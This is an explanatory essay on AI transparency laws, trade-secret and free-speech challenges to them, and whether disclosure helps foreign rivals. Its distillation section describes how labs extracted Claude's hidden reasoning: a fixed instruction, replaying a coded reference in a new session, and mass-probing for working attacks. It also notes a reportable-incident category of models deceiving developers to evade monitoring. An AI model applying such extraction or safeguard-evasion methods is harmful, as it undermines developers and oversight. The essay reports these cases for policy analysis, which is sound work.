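The law's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The definition excludes clerical errors, which BSA worried companies might have to report. SB 53 probably also did not require Anthropic to report the break-ins it later described to investors, since Anthropic reported no injuries and found no attempt to evade oversight.

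| Rules | Whom they cover | What developers publish | Deadline for reporting a serious incident to the government | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
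| AB 2013 (California) | Anyone who offers generative AI to Californians, with a few exceptions | A summary of training data | None | None of its own | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Much the same large developers as SB 53 | A safety framework | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models, with safety duties for the most powerful | A summary of training data, and summaries of safety documents where needed | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025, with fines possible a year later |

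AB 2013 covers far more companies than SB 53 but requires much less of them. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), it has no size threshold and covers systems released as far back as January 2022. Developers must address 12 topics, including who owns or supplied the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. A rival could not do much with OpenAI's summary, which sorts its data into broad groups such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018.

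New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to follow SB 53 closely. The amended law keeps a shorter deadline than SB 53 for reporting incidents and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The European code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most powerful models, and to publish a summary only if that helps to assess or reduce the risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and Meta refused to sign. xAI signed the safety chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright, which is consistent with its objection to California's training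 data law.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at overturning some state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including any that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. He also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the plan depends on courts, Congress, or agencies with the power to override state laws. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

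In August 2026 the Justice Department backed xAI in court over a Minnesota law, but that law bans AI tools that undress people in photographs and does not concern disclosure (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Some members of Congress want more disclosure. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes a bipartisan House bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission set transparency rules for training data.

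### What goes to the state in confidence, and what developers can redact

Before passing SB 53, legislators amended it so that assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use go to California's Office of Emergency Services instead of to the public. A large developer sends the office a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes in writing. California's public records law doesn't apply to these summaries or to incident reports. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly account of incidents, with the details combined and the names removed.

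The amendment answers the objection that rivals could learn about a model before its release by reading a published assessment. But it relies on an agency that usually handles wildfires and earthquakes to check the assessment, and the agency receives a summary written by the company itself. If the summary leaves something out, the public won't know, and the agency may not either.

SB 53 allows developers to redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets, which is one reason xAI challenged it.

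Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, examined the redaction clauses in SB 53, RAISE and two other bills while they were still drafts. If a developer invented a very efficient safety test that a competitor could copy from the basic idea alone, it could redact the entire test and still comply fully, and readers could not judge whether the test was any good. Companies can also redact information that only might be a trade secret, because a claim of secrecy usually stands until somebody contests it in court. Hattingh would let the state challenge redactions, as it can for hazardous chemicals and, in several states, for fracking fluids. He would also forbid redacting information that the public needs in order to understand a catastrophic risk, unless there is a reason other than trade secrecy. As enacted, SB 53 still lets the developer decide first what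 to redact and has no special procedure for contesting that decision.

### Why publication might be a taking

The Fifth Amendment says that the government may not take private property for public use without just compensation. If a state builds a road across a farm, it must pay the farmer. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, applies this rule to compulsory disclosure in general. It argues that a trade secret is also property, and that publishing it destroys it more completely than a road destroys a farm, because the owner can never make it secret again. The public should therefore pay for the information if it wants it. AI developers have more reason than most to make this argument, since they often can't rely on a patent or a copyright instead.

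Even if the argument succeeds, it entitles the developer to payment but doesn't forbid the state to publish. But in the earlier example, publishing the training method cost the developer $600 million in earnings, so a state that forced publication might owe about that much. Few legislatures would pay that for a disclosure, so a right to compensation could prevent disclosure almost as effectively as a ban.

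The argument also has little to say against confidential disclosure, unless the regulator uses the secret to help a competitor.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects trade secrets as property. Monsanto had given the EPA research data to register its pesticides, and Congress later let the agency use such data when considering competitors' products and publish some of it. The Court held that the government's obligation depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, federal law guaranteed that applicants' trade secrets would be kept confidential, so the government had to pay if it broke that guarantee for data from those years. From 1978, applicants could know before submitting data that the law allowed the agency to use and publish it, so Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted under those terms.

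In a footnote in *Monsanto*, the Court distinguished two ways a company might lose money from a disclosure. If rivals use the data to improve their own products, the company may have lost property. But if the data show that its product has harmful side effects and customers stop buying it, the fall in profits is not the taking of a trade secret, because it results from customers' lower opinion of the product. By that reasoning, a state that required a developer to disclose that its model deceives people would owe the developer nothing for the customers it lost as a result.

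### The Penn Central factors

When a regulation reduces the value of property without eliminating it, courts usually apply three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978): how much economic damage the rule does, whether it upsets expectations the owner reasonably relied on when investing, and the "character" of the government's action. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, calls the meaning of the last factor "often mysterious". In practice, judges use it to consider how closely the rule resembles an outright seizure and what public purpose it serves.

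The developers' best precedent is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts required cigarette makers to report the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish them where this could reduce risks to public health. A federal appeals court struck the law down, even though the product was lethal and the state's purpose was to protect health. Musser says it is the only time a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. But the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publishing a secret formula destroys the property completely, so the state must pay compensation whatever its purpose. The other thought this rule applied only to land, but found that the law failed the *Penn Central* test. The decision also binds courts in only a few northeastern states and Puerto Rico, while most of the big American AI developers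 are in California.

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, was less sympathetic in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon makes drug companies report the reasons for certain price increases, and its agency can publish even trade secrets if the public interest requires it. The trial court had ruled for the drug makers' association, PhRMA, according to the property law blog Inverse Condemnation. The Ninth Circuit agreed that trade secrets are property but reversed. Because PhRMA had challenged the publication clause as a whole, it had to show that every possible use of the clause would be a taking. Oregon had received thousands of claimed trade secrets but had published none. A company whose secret the state had published, or was about to publish, would have a much better case.

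For AI, the most important factor is probably what developers could reasonably expect. In its petition to the Supreme Court, PhRMA (2026) complains that the Ninth Circuit left drug makers with no reasonable expectation of secrecy. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026), the question for the justices is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack such expectations. If they do, drug makers would have little protection because governments have regulated them for a century. Oddly, AI developers could then claim more protection because hardly anyone had regulated them.

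Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, responds that AI regulation was so new when xAI developed its training methods that nobody could reasonably assume the rules would stay the same. California also had a long record of making companies disclose things such as the chemicals in cleaning products and cookware. This argument is stronger for future models than for old ones, because a developer can decide not to release its next model in California but can't withhold one it already released in 2022.

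Hattingh warns in an earlier article that the clause protecting SB 53 from a takings claim could make a stricter law easier to challenge. Because the clause always lets developers redact their trade secrets, they come to expect secrecy, and a court may later treat that expectation as reasonable.

A state might avoid the problem by making disclosure a condition of doing business, as Congress did with pesticides after 1978. Legal scholars disagree about how far this approach can go, and the Supreme Court narrowed it in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The government had demanded part of raisin growers' crops, arguing that it could attach conditions to the right to sell raisins. Chief Justice Roberts rejected the comparison with *Monsanto*, explaining that raisins are "a healthy snack" and not dangerous pesticides. A state can probably ask more of a company that sells something hazardous,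 so what it can require of frontier AI firms would again depend on how dangerous their models are.

### Did courts once put the public first?

Amy Kapczynski, a law professor at Yale, argues in *The Public History of Trade Secrets* (2022) that the idea that trade secrecy can protect companies from regulation is fairly recent. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, judges protected companies against employees and competitors who stole their secrets, but generally refused to let companies use those secrets to escape laws that served the public, such as food labeling rules.

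In *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919), Kansas wanted a manufacturer to state on the label how much of each ingredient its table syrup contained. The company objected that this would reveal its formula. The Supreme Court ruled for Kansas, holding that a manufacturer's right to keep its compounds and processes secret was subject to the state's power to make it describe its product fairly. If that was the settled view, the long American history of trade secret protection that xAI appeals to supports disclosure laws rather than xAI's challenge to them.

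Defenders of secrecy can reply that the old cases concerned a different question. The companies argued that the state had no power to make them disclose anything, and they lost. They did not ask whether the state had to pay for the secrets it disclosed, and the modern law on when a regulation amounts to a taking had hardly begun. A list of proportions also leaves out how the syrup is made, so it isn't a full recipe. Whatever judges thought in 1919, *Monsanto* is now the law, and Musser notes that the Supreme Court continues to cite it with approval.

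The reply is right that the history doesn't determine whether a state has to pay. But in *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court relied on *Corn Products* when it rejected the company's claim to data submitted after 1978, so part of the older rule still applies. A company that knows the terms before it submits information has a weak complaint if the state keeps to them.

### X.AI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Its complaint called the law "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Simpson (2026) reports in *xAI v. Bonta*. xAI argued that the law took its property without compensation, forced it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and was too vague to follow. The day after suing, it posted a short summary of its training data that, it said, revealed no trade secrets. Full compliance, it argued,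 would require more.

xAI says its secrets are its judgments about which datasets to use and how to use them. The bolder form of its property claim was that publication is an outright seizure, an argument Hattingh believes has never succeeded for a trade secret. The other form was that AB 2013 fails the *Penn Central* test.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had the right to sue, because California would not rule out enforcing the law against it. But xAI had not shown that it would probably win on any of its three claims, as it had to do to get the injunction.

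The property claim failed because xAI would not say what its secrets were. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI conceded that many developers' datasets overlap, but argued that the differences matter to competition. xAI never alleged that its own datasets were unique, or much larger or smaller than its rivals', or that it cleaned its data in a distinctive way. Bernal accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, but found that xAI had relied too much on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (order quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

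A company that asks a court to protect a trade secret has to describe it, but courts routinely let companies file the details under seal. xAI can still do so as the case goes on.

xAI did better on speech. When a government makes a company publish something, courts apply one of three tests, which Sokhansanj and Arnold set out:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive this.
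- Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- Under the most lenient test, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the state can require purely factual and uncontroversial statements about a product if they reasonably relate to a substantial interest and don't burden the company unduly.

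Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models, which ruled out strict scrutiny. He seemed inclined to consider them factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has used the more lenient test for such disclosures only in cases of misleading advertising. He didn't believe xAI's claim that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he thought it was too early to say whether AB 2013 requires more than necessary, and he wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning its speech claim.

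The vagueness claim fared worst. xAI said the law never defines "dataset", but Bernal pointed out that xAI's own complaint used the word throughout without apparent difficulty.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California's brief in July called the summaries "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting the state, compared them to the ingredient labels on food. It noted that xAI's own lawyers had compared training data to ingredients when they argued that the data were secret. xAI replied in September that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect.

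The judges heard the case on November 18, and one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI. Bernal has paused the rest of the case in the meantime, and developers still have to publish their summaries.

The Supreme Court may hear the Oregon case, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day* (2026). xAI filed a brief supporting PhRMA in March, according to the Court's docket. In June the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*.

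### How detailed a law would have to be

Bernal did not decide whether xAI's training data are trade secrets, whether publishing them would be a taking, or what California would owe if it were. He also had no reason to consider SB 53. The Ninth Circuit may not settle these questions either, because xAI has asked it only for temporary relief.

The property argument works only against a law that requires developers to disclose something a rival could use. Hattingh's examples help show which details would qualify. A developer can say that it filters its data without revealing the rule that makes its filter unusually good, and it can list its sources without saying how it divides the data between the early and late stages of training. A law that required developers to disclose the filtering rule, this division, or the proportions in which they mix their data would probably cover real trade secrets.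 Musser expects that some disclosure laws will eventually require this much detail.

The names of sources are harder to classify. Everyone assumes that developers train on Wikipedia, so disclosing it reveals nothing. But if one developer has found an obscure archive that makes its model much better at chemistry, the name alone might be very valuable to a competitor. xAI's argument about partial lists is good in such a case, though xAI would have to show that it has such a source.

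Europe already requires more detail about training data than California does. The official template for training data summaries under the AI Act requires large developers to list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, by amount of content scraped. A developer that publishes this list in Europe can't tell a California court that the same domains are secret. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the European market before August 2025, so xAI may not yet have had to publish such a list for its older models.

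SB 53 is much safer from a property claim, since developers can redact their trade secrets and the public's interest in preventing mass deaths is stronger than its interest in comparing chatbots. A legislature that wanted to go further could copy the pesticide system and let an arbitrator decide what a published secret was worth. Musser thinks a court would then be unlikely to strike down the whole law, because companies would have a way to get compensation. Massachusetts lost *Philip Morris* partly because its law gave companies no way to get it.

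### Why speech may be the greater threat to SB 53

The First Amendment argument is broader than the property argument. It can apply to information that was never a trade secret, and the state can't cure a violation by paying compensation. It may also apply to confidential reports, if Perault reads *NetChoice v. Bonta* correctly.

Recent cases roughly fit Perault's view that governments can compel facts more easily than opinions. Sokhansanj and Arnold find that courts are also wary of laws that make companies adopt the government's view of a disputed question. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation, because the reports required them to take positions on politically charged subjects. It also blocked a requirement that online services assess the risks their products posed to children.

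AB 2013 mostly requires facts, but SB 53 also requires risk assessments, which are partly judgments. On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report the greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risks (Law360, *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). Climate risk is a different subject, and companies' forecasts about it go to investors, but if the court treats forecasts of AI catastrophes the same way, a challenge to SB 53's risk assessments could succeed.

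California could reduce the danger by collecting documents and publishing them itself. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit noted that courts have repeatedly preferred this to making a company speak to the public directly, because it leaves the company free to say what it likes to its customers. That would help the state against the speech claim but not the property claim, since a trade secret is lost whether the state or the company publishes it.

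## The argument that disclosure helps foreign rivals

When a state makes a developer publish a trade secret, Chinese companies can read it as easily as American ones, and the developer is less able to stop them from using it. An American competitor that steals a method may end up in an American court, but a lab in Beijing or Hangzhou has little to fear from one, and California can't make that lab publish its own methods in return. AI also has military uses, so a leak abroad could harm the public even after the developer has earned back what it spent. This argument therefore doesn't weaken at that point, as the argument about innovation does.

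Different disclosures could help a foreign rival in different ways. From a report, a rival might learn how to do something, or merely that it can be done. It might learn where a model's safeguards are weak. It might also learn how far behind it is, which could make everyone hurry and take less care.

### Distillation campaigns

Chinese labs clearly want what American developers know, because some have gone to great trouble to extract it from the models themselves. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, so labs there reach them through resellers that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards. The labs then train their own models on Claude's answers.

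Anthropic described these campaigns three times in 2026. It published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) on February 23. In June it wrote to two senators about Alibaba, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Its longest account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out in September. The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so adding up the rows would count some exchanges twice.

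| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts | Disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Before February 23, 2026 | Over 16 million, including over 13 million by MiniMax | About 24,000 | February |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | June |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak | September |
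| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network | September |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not given | September |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day run | September |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | September |

Much of the effort went into getting Claude's reasoning, the text that the model produces before it answers. Anthropic hides the full reasoning because it makes excellent training material. Alibaba added the same instruction to each request, which made Claude write its reasoning into the answer. Claude returns a coded reference in place of its full reasoning, and Moonshot and DeepSeek saved this reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. Anthropic also found that both labs had passed some of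 their customers' questions to Claude without telling the customers. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days.

Anthropic has a stake in this accusation, since it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them chips. But three American agencies have made much the same accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their strategy. Some of its details are odd. Most of the models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train R1 and V3 came out after R1's first release in January 2025, so they could have helped only with later versions. The models listed for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away.

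Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, report a Chinese reply in the state-run newspaper Global Times. They quote Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian calls distillation a common technique and thinks Anthropic is trying to hold China back. Distillation is indeed common, and American developers routinely use it on their own models, but that doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts and stolen cards. (In September, Anthropic said that SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.)

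The campaigns show that rivals would use a published method if they had one. They are weaker evidence that disclosure laws are dangerous, because the labs took what they got from products on sale. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public couldn't use. A developer could end distillation by not selling its best models, but then it couldn't pay for the next ones.

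Defenders of secrecy can reply that distillation copies what a model does without revealing how its developer built it. A rival lab still needs a good model of its own to train on the transcripts, and a published training method could help it get much more out of them. This is a good reason to keep training methods out of public reports, but it gives little reason to withhold a finding that a model deceived its testers.

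Distillation also gives developers a reason to disclose more about some things. The NSA, CISA and FBI want AI companies, cloud providers and the government to pool what they know about distillation attacks, because each company sees only the attacks aimed at itself. Anthropic adds that people who don't know about distillation will take China's rapid progress as proof that chip controls have failed. If Anthropic had kept the attacks secret, Congress would have had worse information about its China policy, and the Chinese labs would still have learned just as much.

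### News that something is possible

The launch of OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview is the clearest recent case in which news alone may have helped rivals. The announcement on September 12, 2024 included charts showing that the model improved with more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with more time to think. DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online ten weeks later, on November 20, and Alibaba released one about a week after that. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, with its weights and a paper explaining the method.

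OpenAI's announcement probably helped, but it can't have been the only cause. DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before the announcement, so it was already working on something similar. It may also have distilled American models by then, if the agencies' dates are right.

Rivals watch each other's launches closely. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

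Developers announce many capabilities voluntarily, sometimes even those of models that the public can't use. Anthropic, for example, has talked publicly about Mythos Preview and, as Chen and Zhang report, warned in its June letter that distillation would help China match that model's abilities. A disclosure law would therefore mainly reveal capabilities that developers have told nobody about, and confidential reporting would keep those from rivals.

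### Where the safeguards are weak

Zhipu's behavior gives some support to the Business Software Alliance's worry that published safety protocols could guide bad actors. In 2026 Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. A public ranking of models by how easily their safeguards give way would have made that choice easier.

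Rivals can find a model's weaknesses without the developer disclosing them. Another lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to see which would make it reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the lab built a larger attack from the few that worked. Anyone who can use a model can test it this way, so keeping a weakness secret mainly gives the developer time to fix it.

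That supports delaying publication, as is usual with software flaws, but not withholding a weakness from regulators. SB 53 already lets developers redact whatever would harm cybersecurity. Anthropic publicly described the trick with the coded reference while it was still adding defenses against it, so it evidently thought the description would help other developers more than it would help attackers.

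### Does knowing a rival's position make a race more dangerous?

A less obvious argument is that disclosing even a harmless-looking fact could do damage by intensifying a race between developers. If two developers learn that they are almost level, each may cut its safety work to get ahead.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

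Suppose there are two teams and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it. But it had an even chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut costs it *ε*/2 on average. The gain and the cost balance when *s* = *μ*/(2*e*). Similar reasoning gives the winner's safety when each team knows only its own capability, and when both know both. In the last case it depends on the lead, *Δ*, between the two capabilities:

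$$s_{\text{nothing known}} = \frac{\mu}{2e} \qquad s_{\text{own known}} = \frac{c}{1+e} \qquad s_{\text{both known}} = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

Safety can't go above 1, so any larger answer means complete safety.

Now let *μ* be 2 and *e* be 1, and suppose team A has a capability of 1.6 and team B has 1.2. Team A wins every time, but it takes very different risks:

| What the teams know | A's safety | Chance of disaster with this pair | Average over all pairs |
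|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 0.8 | 20% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 0.4 | 60% | 42% |

When both capabilities are known, B would drop every precaution to win, because it considers A's victory as bad as a disaster. A can therefore stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead of 0.4.

Knowing a rival's capability doesn't always increase the risk. If B's capability were 0.4, A would see that it was 1.2 ahead and could take every precaution, whereas it would still run a 20% risk if it knew only its own capability. Knowledge raises the average risk because close contests happen often enough to outweigh such cases. But when enmity is lower, knowledge can reduce the average risk. With *e* and *μ* both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they also know each other's.

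Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that teams might not know their own prospects, since nobody knew which kind of research would lead to powerful AI. Developers now test their own models constantly, so the safe first row of the table no longer applies. That leaves a choice between 33% and 42%, a much smaller difference.

Even that difference depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a chance of winning that rises with the score. Writing *k* for each side's score, A's chance is

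$$\Pr(\text{A wins}) = \frac{\exp(m k_A)}{\exp(m k_A) + \exp(m k_B)}$$

where *m* measures how decisive the race is. If A's score is 0.4 higher than B's, A wins about 60% of the time when *m* is 1 and about 98% of the time when *m* is 10.

They found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners does little to help a team, so close rivals have less reason to do it. Rivals who discover that they are far apart still feel less pressure to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues' result is the extreme case, in which luck plays no part.

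Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is an improved version of an old one and everyone knows what to do next. This description fits the training of ever larger models on more computing power fairly well, but it fits less well when progress depends on finding a new idea. Ignorance of a rival's progress can also start a race. They quote Albert Einstein, who said that if he had known Germany's atomic program would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb."

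In both models each team chooses its safety once. Real developers can watch each other and respond, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that this can reverse the result. Two companies each choose how fast to advance, and the risk of a disaster that would ruin both begins when the leader gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger is great enough, each may hold back as long as the other does. But if a company can hide its progress for a lag of *L* before it releases a model, and safety research moves at a fraction *g* of the companies' top speed, the company can cheat and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before anyone notices. With a lag of six months and safety research at half speed, that lead is three months' worth of work. A longer lag makes cheating more tempting, so Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can gain by revealing their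 internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators.

This doesn't help if companies think the danger is small, because then they race regardless of what they know. But it changes what a disclosure should contain. A rival deciding whether to hold back needs to know how far the other company has got, and it can learn that without learning how the company made its progress.

There is little evidence from experiments with people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, which supports the worry about telling a rival that it is losing. Players also responded to whether their opponent had previously chosen safe or unsafe development, so showing a rival that you are careful might help. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that racing encourages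 secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. In that case, some of the secrecy results from the race and does nothing to prevent one.

### Keeping secrets from a rival but not from the government

Every version of the argument so far gives a reason to keep information from rivals, but not from the developer's own government. If China is the concern, developers should especially want American officials to be informed. The officials who decide on chip controls and military spending need to know what American models can do, and they can't learn that from press releases. The pesticide rules described earlier already distinguish between the government and foreign competitors in this way.

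The argument also assumes that developers keep their secrets, but their record is mixed. On October 9, 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026). OpenAI said it saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November.

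The same month, a security startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. It said the agents reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its program for rewarding people who find security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

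Neither case shows a foreign rival getting a training method. The arrest has led only to an accusation, and Cathedral was trying to demonstrate a weakness. Still, a startup got into the business systems of a leading AI company in half a day, and a foreign intelligence service has more people and patience.

In an older and more troubling case, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, according to Metz (2024) in the New York Times article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Its silence left the public unaware for more than a year of a theft the hacker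 already knew about.

The argument about rivals is weakest when a developer wants to hide a theft, because the rival already has the information and secrecy keeps only the public uninformed. Similarly, during the Manhattan Project, Soviet spies were passing on details of the atomic bomb while Harry Truman, as vice president, still knew almost nothing about it. Yet SB 53 requires a developer to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

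### If secrets leak, should governments hear less?

A defender of secrecy can use the same point to argue that if even Anthropic can't keep intruders out, a government agency is unlikely to do better, so every confidential report gives spies another copy to find. The record of American agencies gives this some support. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management admitted that hackers had taken the records of 21.5 million people, including background checks on people with security clearances.

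The extra risk is real, but it gets smaller as the developer's own security gets worse. Suppose there is a chance *p* that a rival steals a secret from the developer, and a separate chance *q* that it steals the same secret from the agency. Telling the agency then adds

$$q(1-p)$$

to the chance that the rival gets it. If *q* is 10% and the developer has a 20% chance of losing the secret anyway, the report adds 8 percentage points. If the developer has a 60% chance of losing it, the report adds only 4. So a developer that loses secrets easily has a worse case for keeping them from the government, at least on this ground.

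An agency that collects reports from every developer is a more attractive target than any one of them, so *q* may rise as more companies report. The calculation omits this point, which favors the defender. The agency's sensible response is to keep less on file. It can ask for test results but not training methods, or send officials to read the most sensitive documents at the developer's offices. Officials would then know as much as before, and there would be fewer copies to steal.

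### Letting China see everything

The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, takes nearly the opposite view. In July 2026 it published *Plan A*, which proposes that the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI and let each other and the public see almost all AI research, including code, designs and experiments. Outsiders could also pay to run their own experiments. Model weights and customers' data would stay secret. If either country disliked what the other was doing, the two would discuss it and might agree to ban it.

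The group thinks this would remove much of the reason to race, because a company that found a better method would have to share it at once. Cheating would also be hard, because thousands of people, including competitors, could read the records. The group accepts that methods would leak to secret projects, but it considers bad regulation the greater danger. It guesses very roughly that about two thirds of the methods would leak, compared with about 14% under a plan that kept researchers and auditors confined to secure data centers.

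Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, is sympathetic to total transparency after running a study of AI companies' risks for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance, so it couldn't simply ask them to describe how they trained their models. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A small group inside METR couldn't discuss the evidence with anyone else for months, until the companies had finished deciding what to redact. New considerations came up as soon as the group could talk to others. Cotra argues that if outsiders could see everything, they wouldn't have to guess beforehand which facts would matter.

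Cotra still doubts that it will happen, because it would wipe out the companies' "ludicrously valuable IP" and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. She expects the world to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors, which METR is trying to build.

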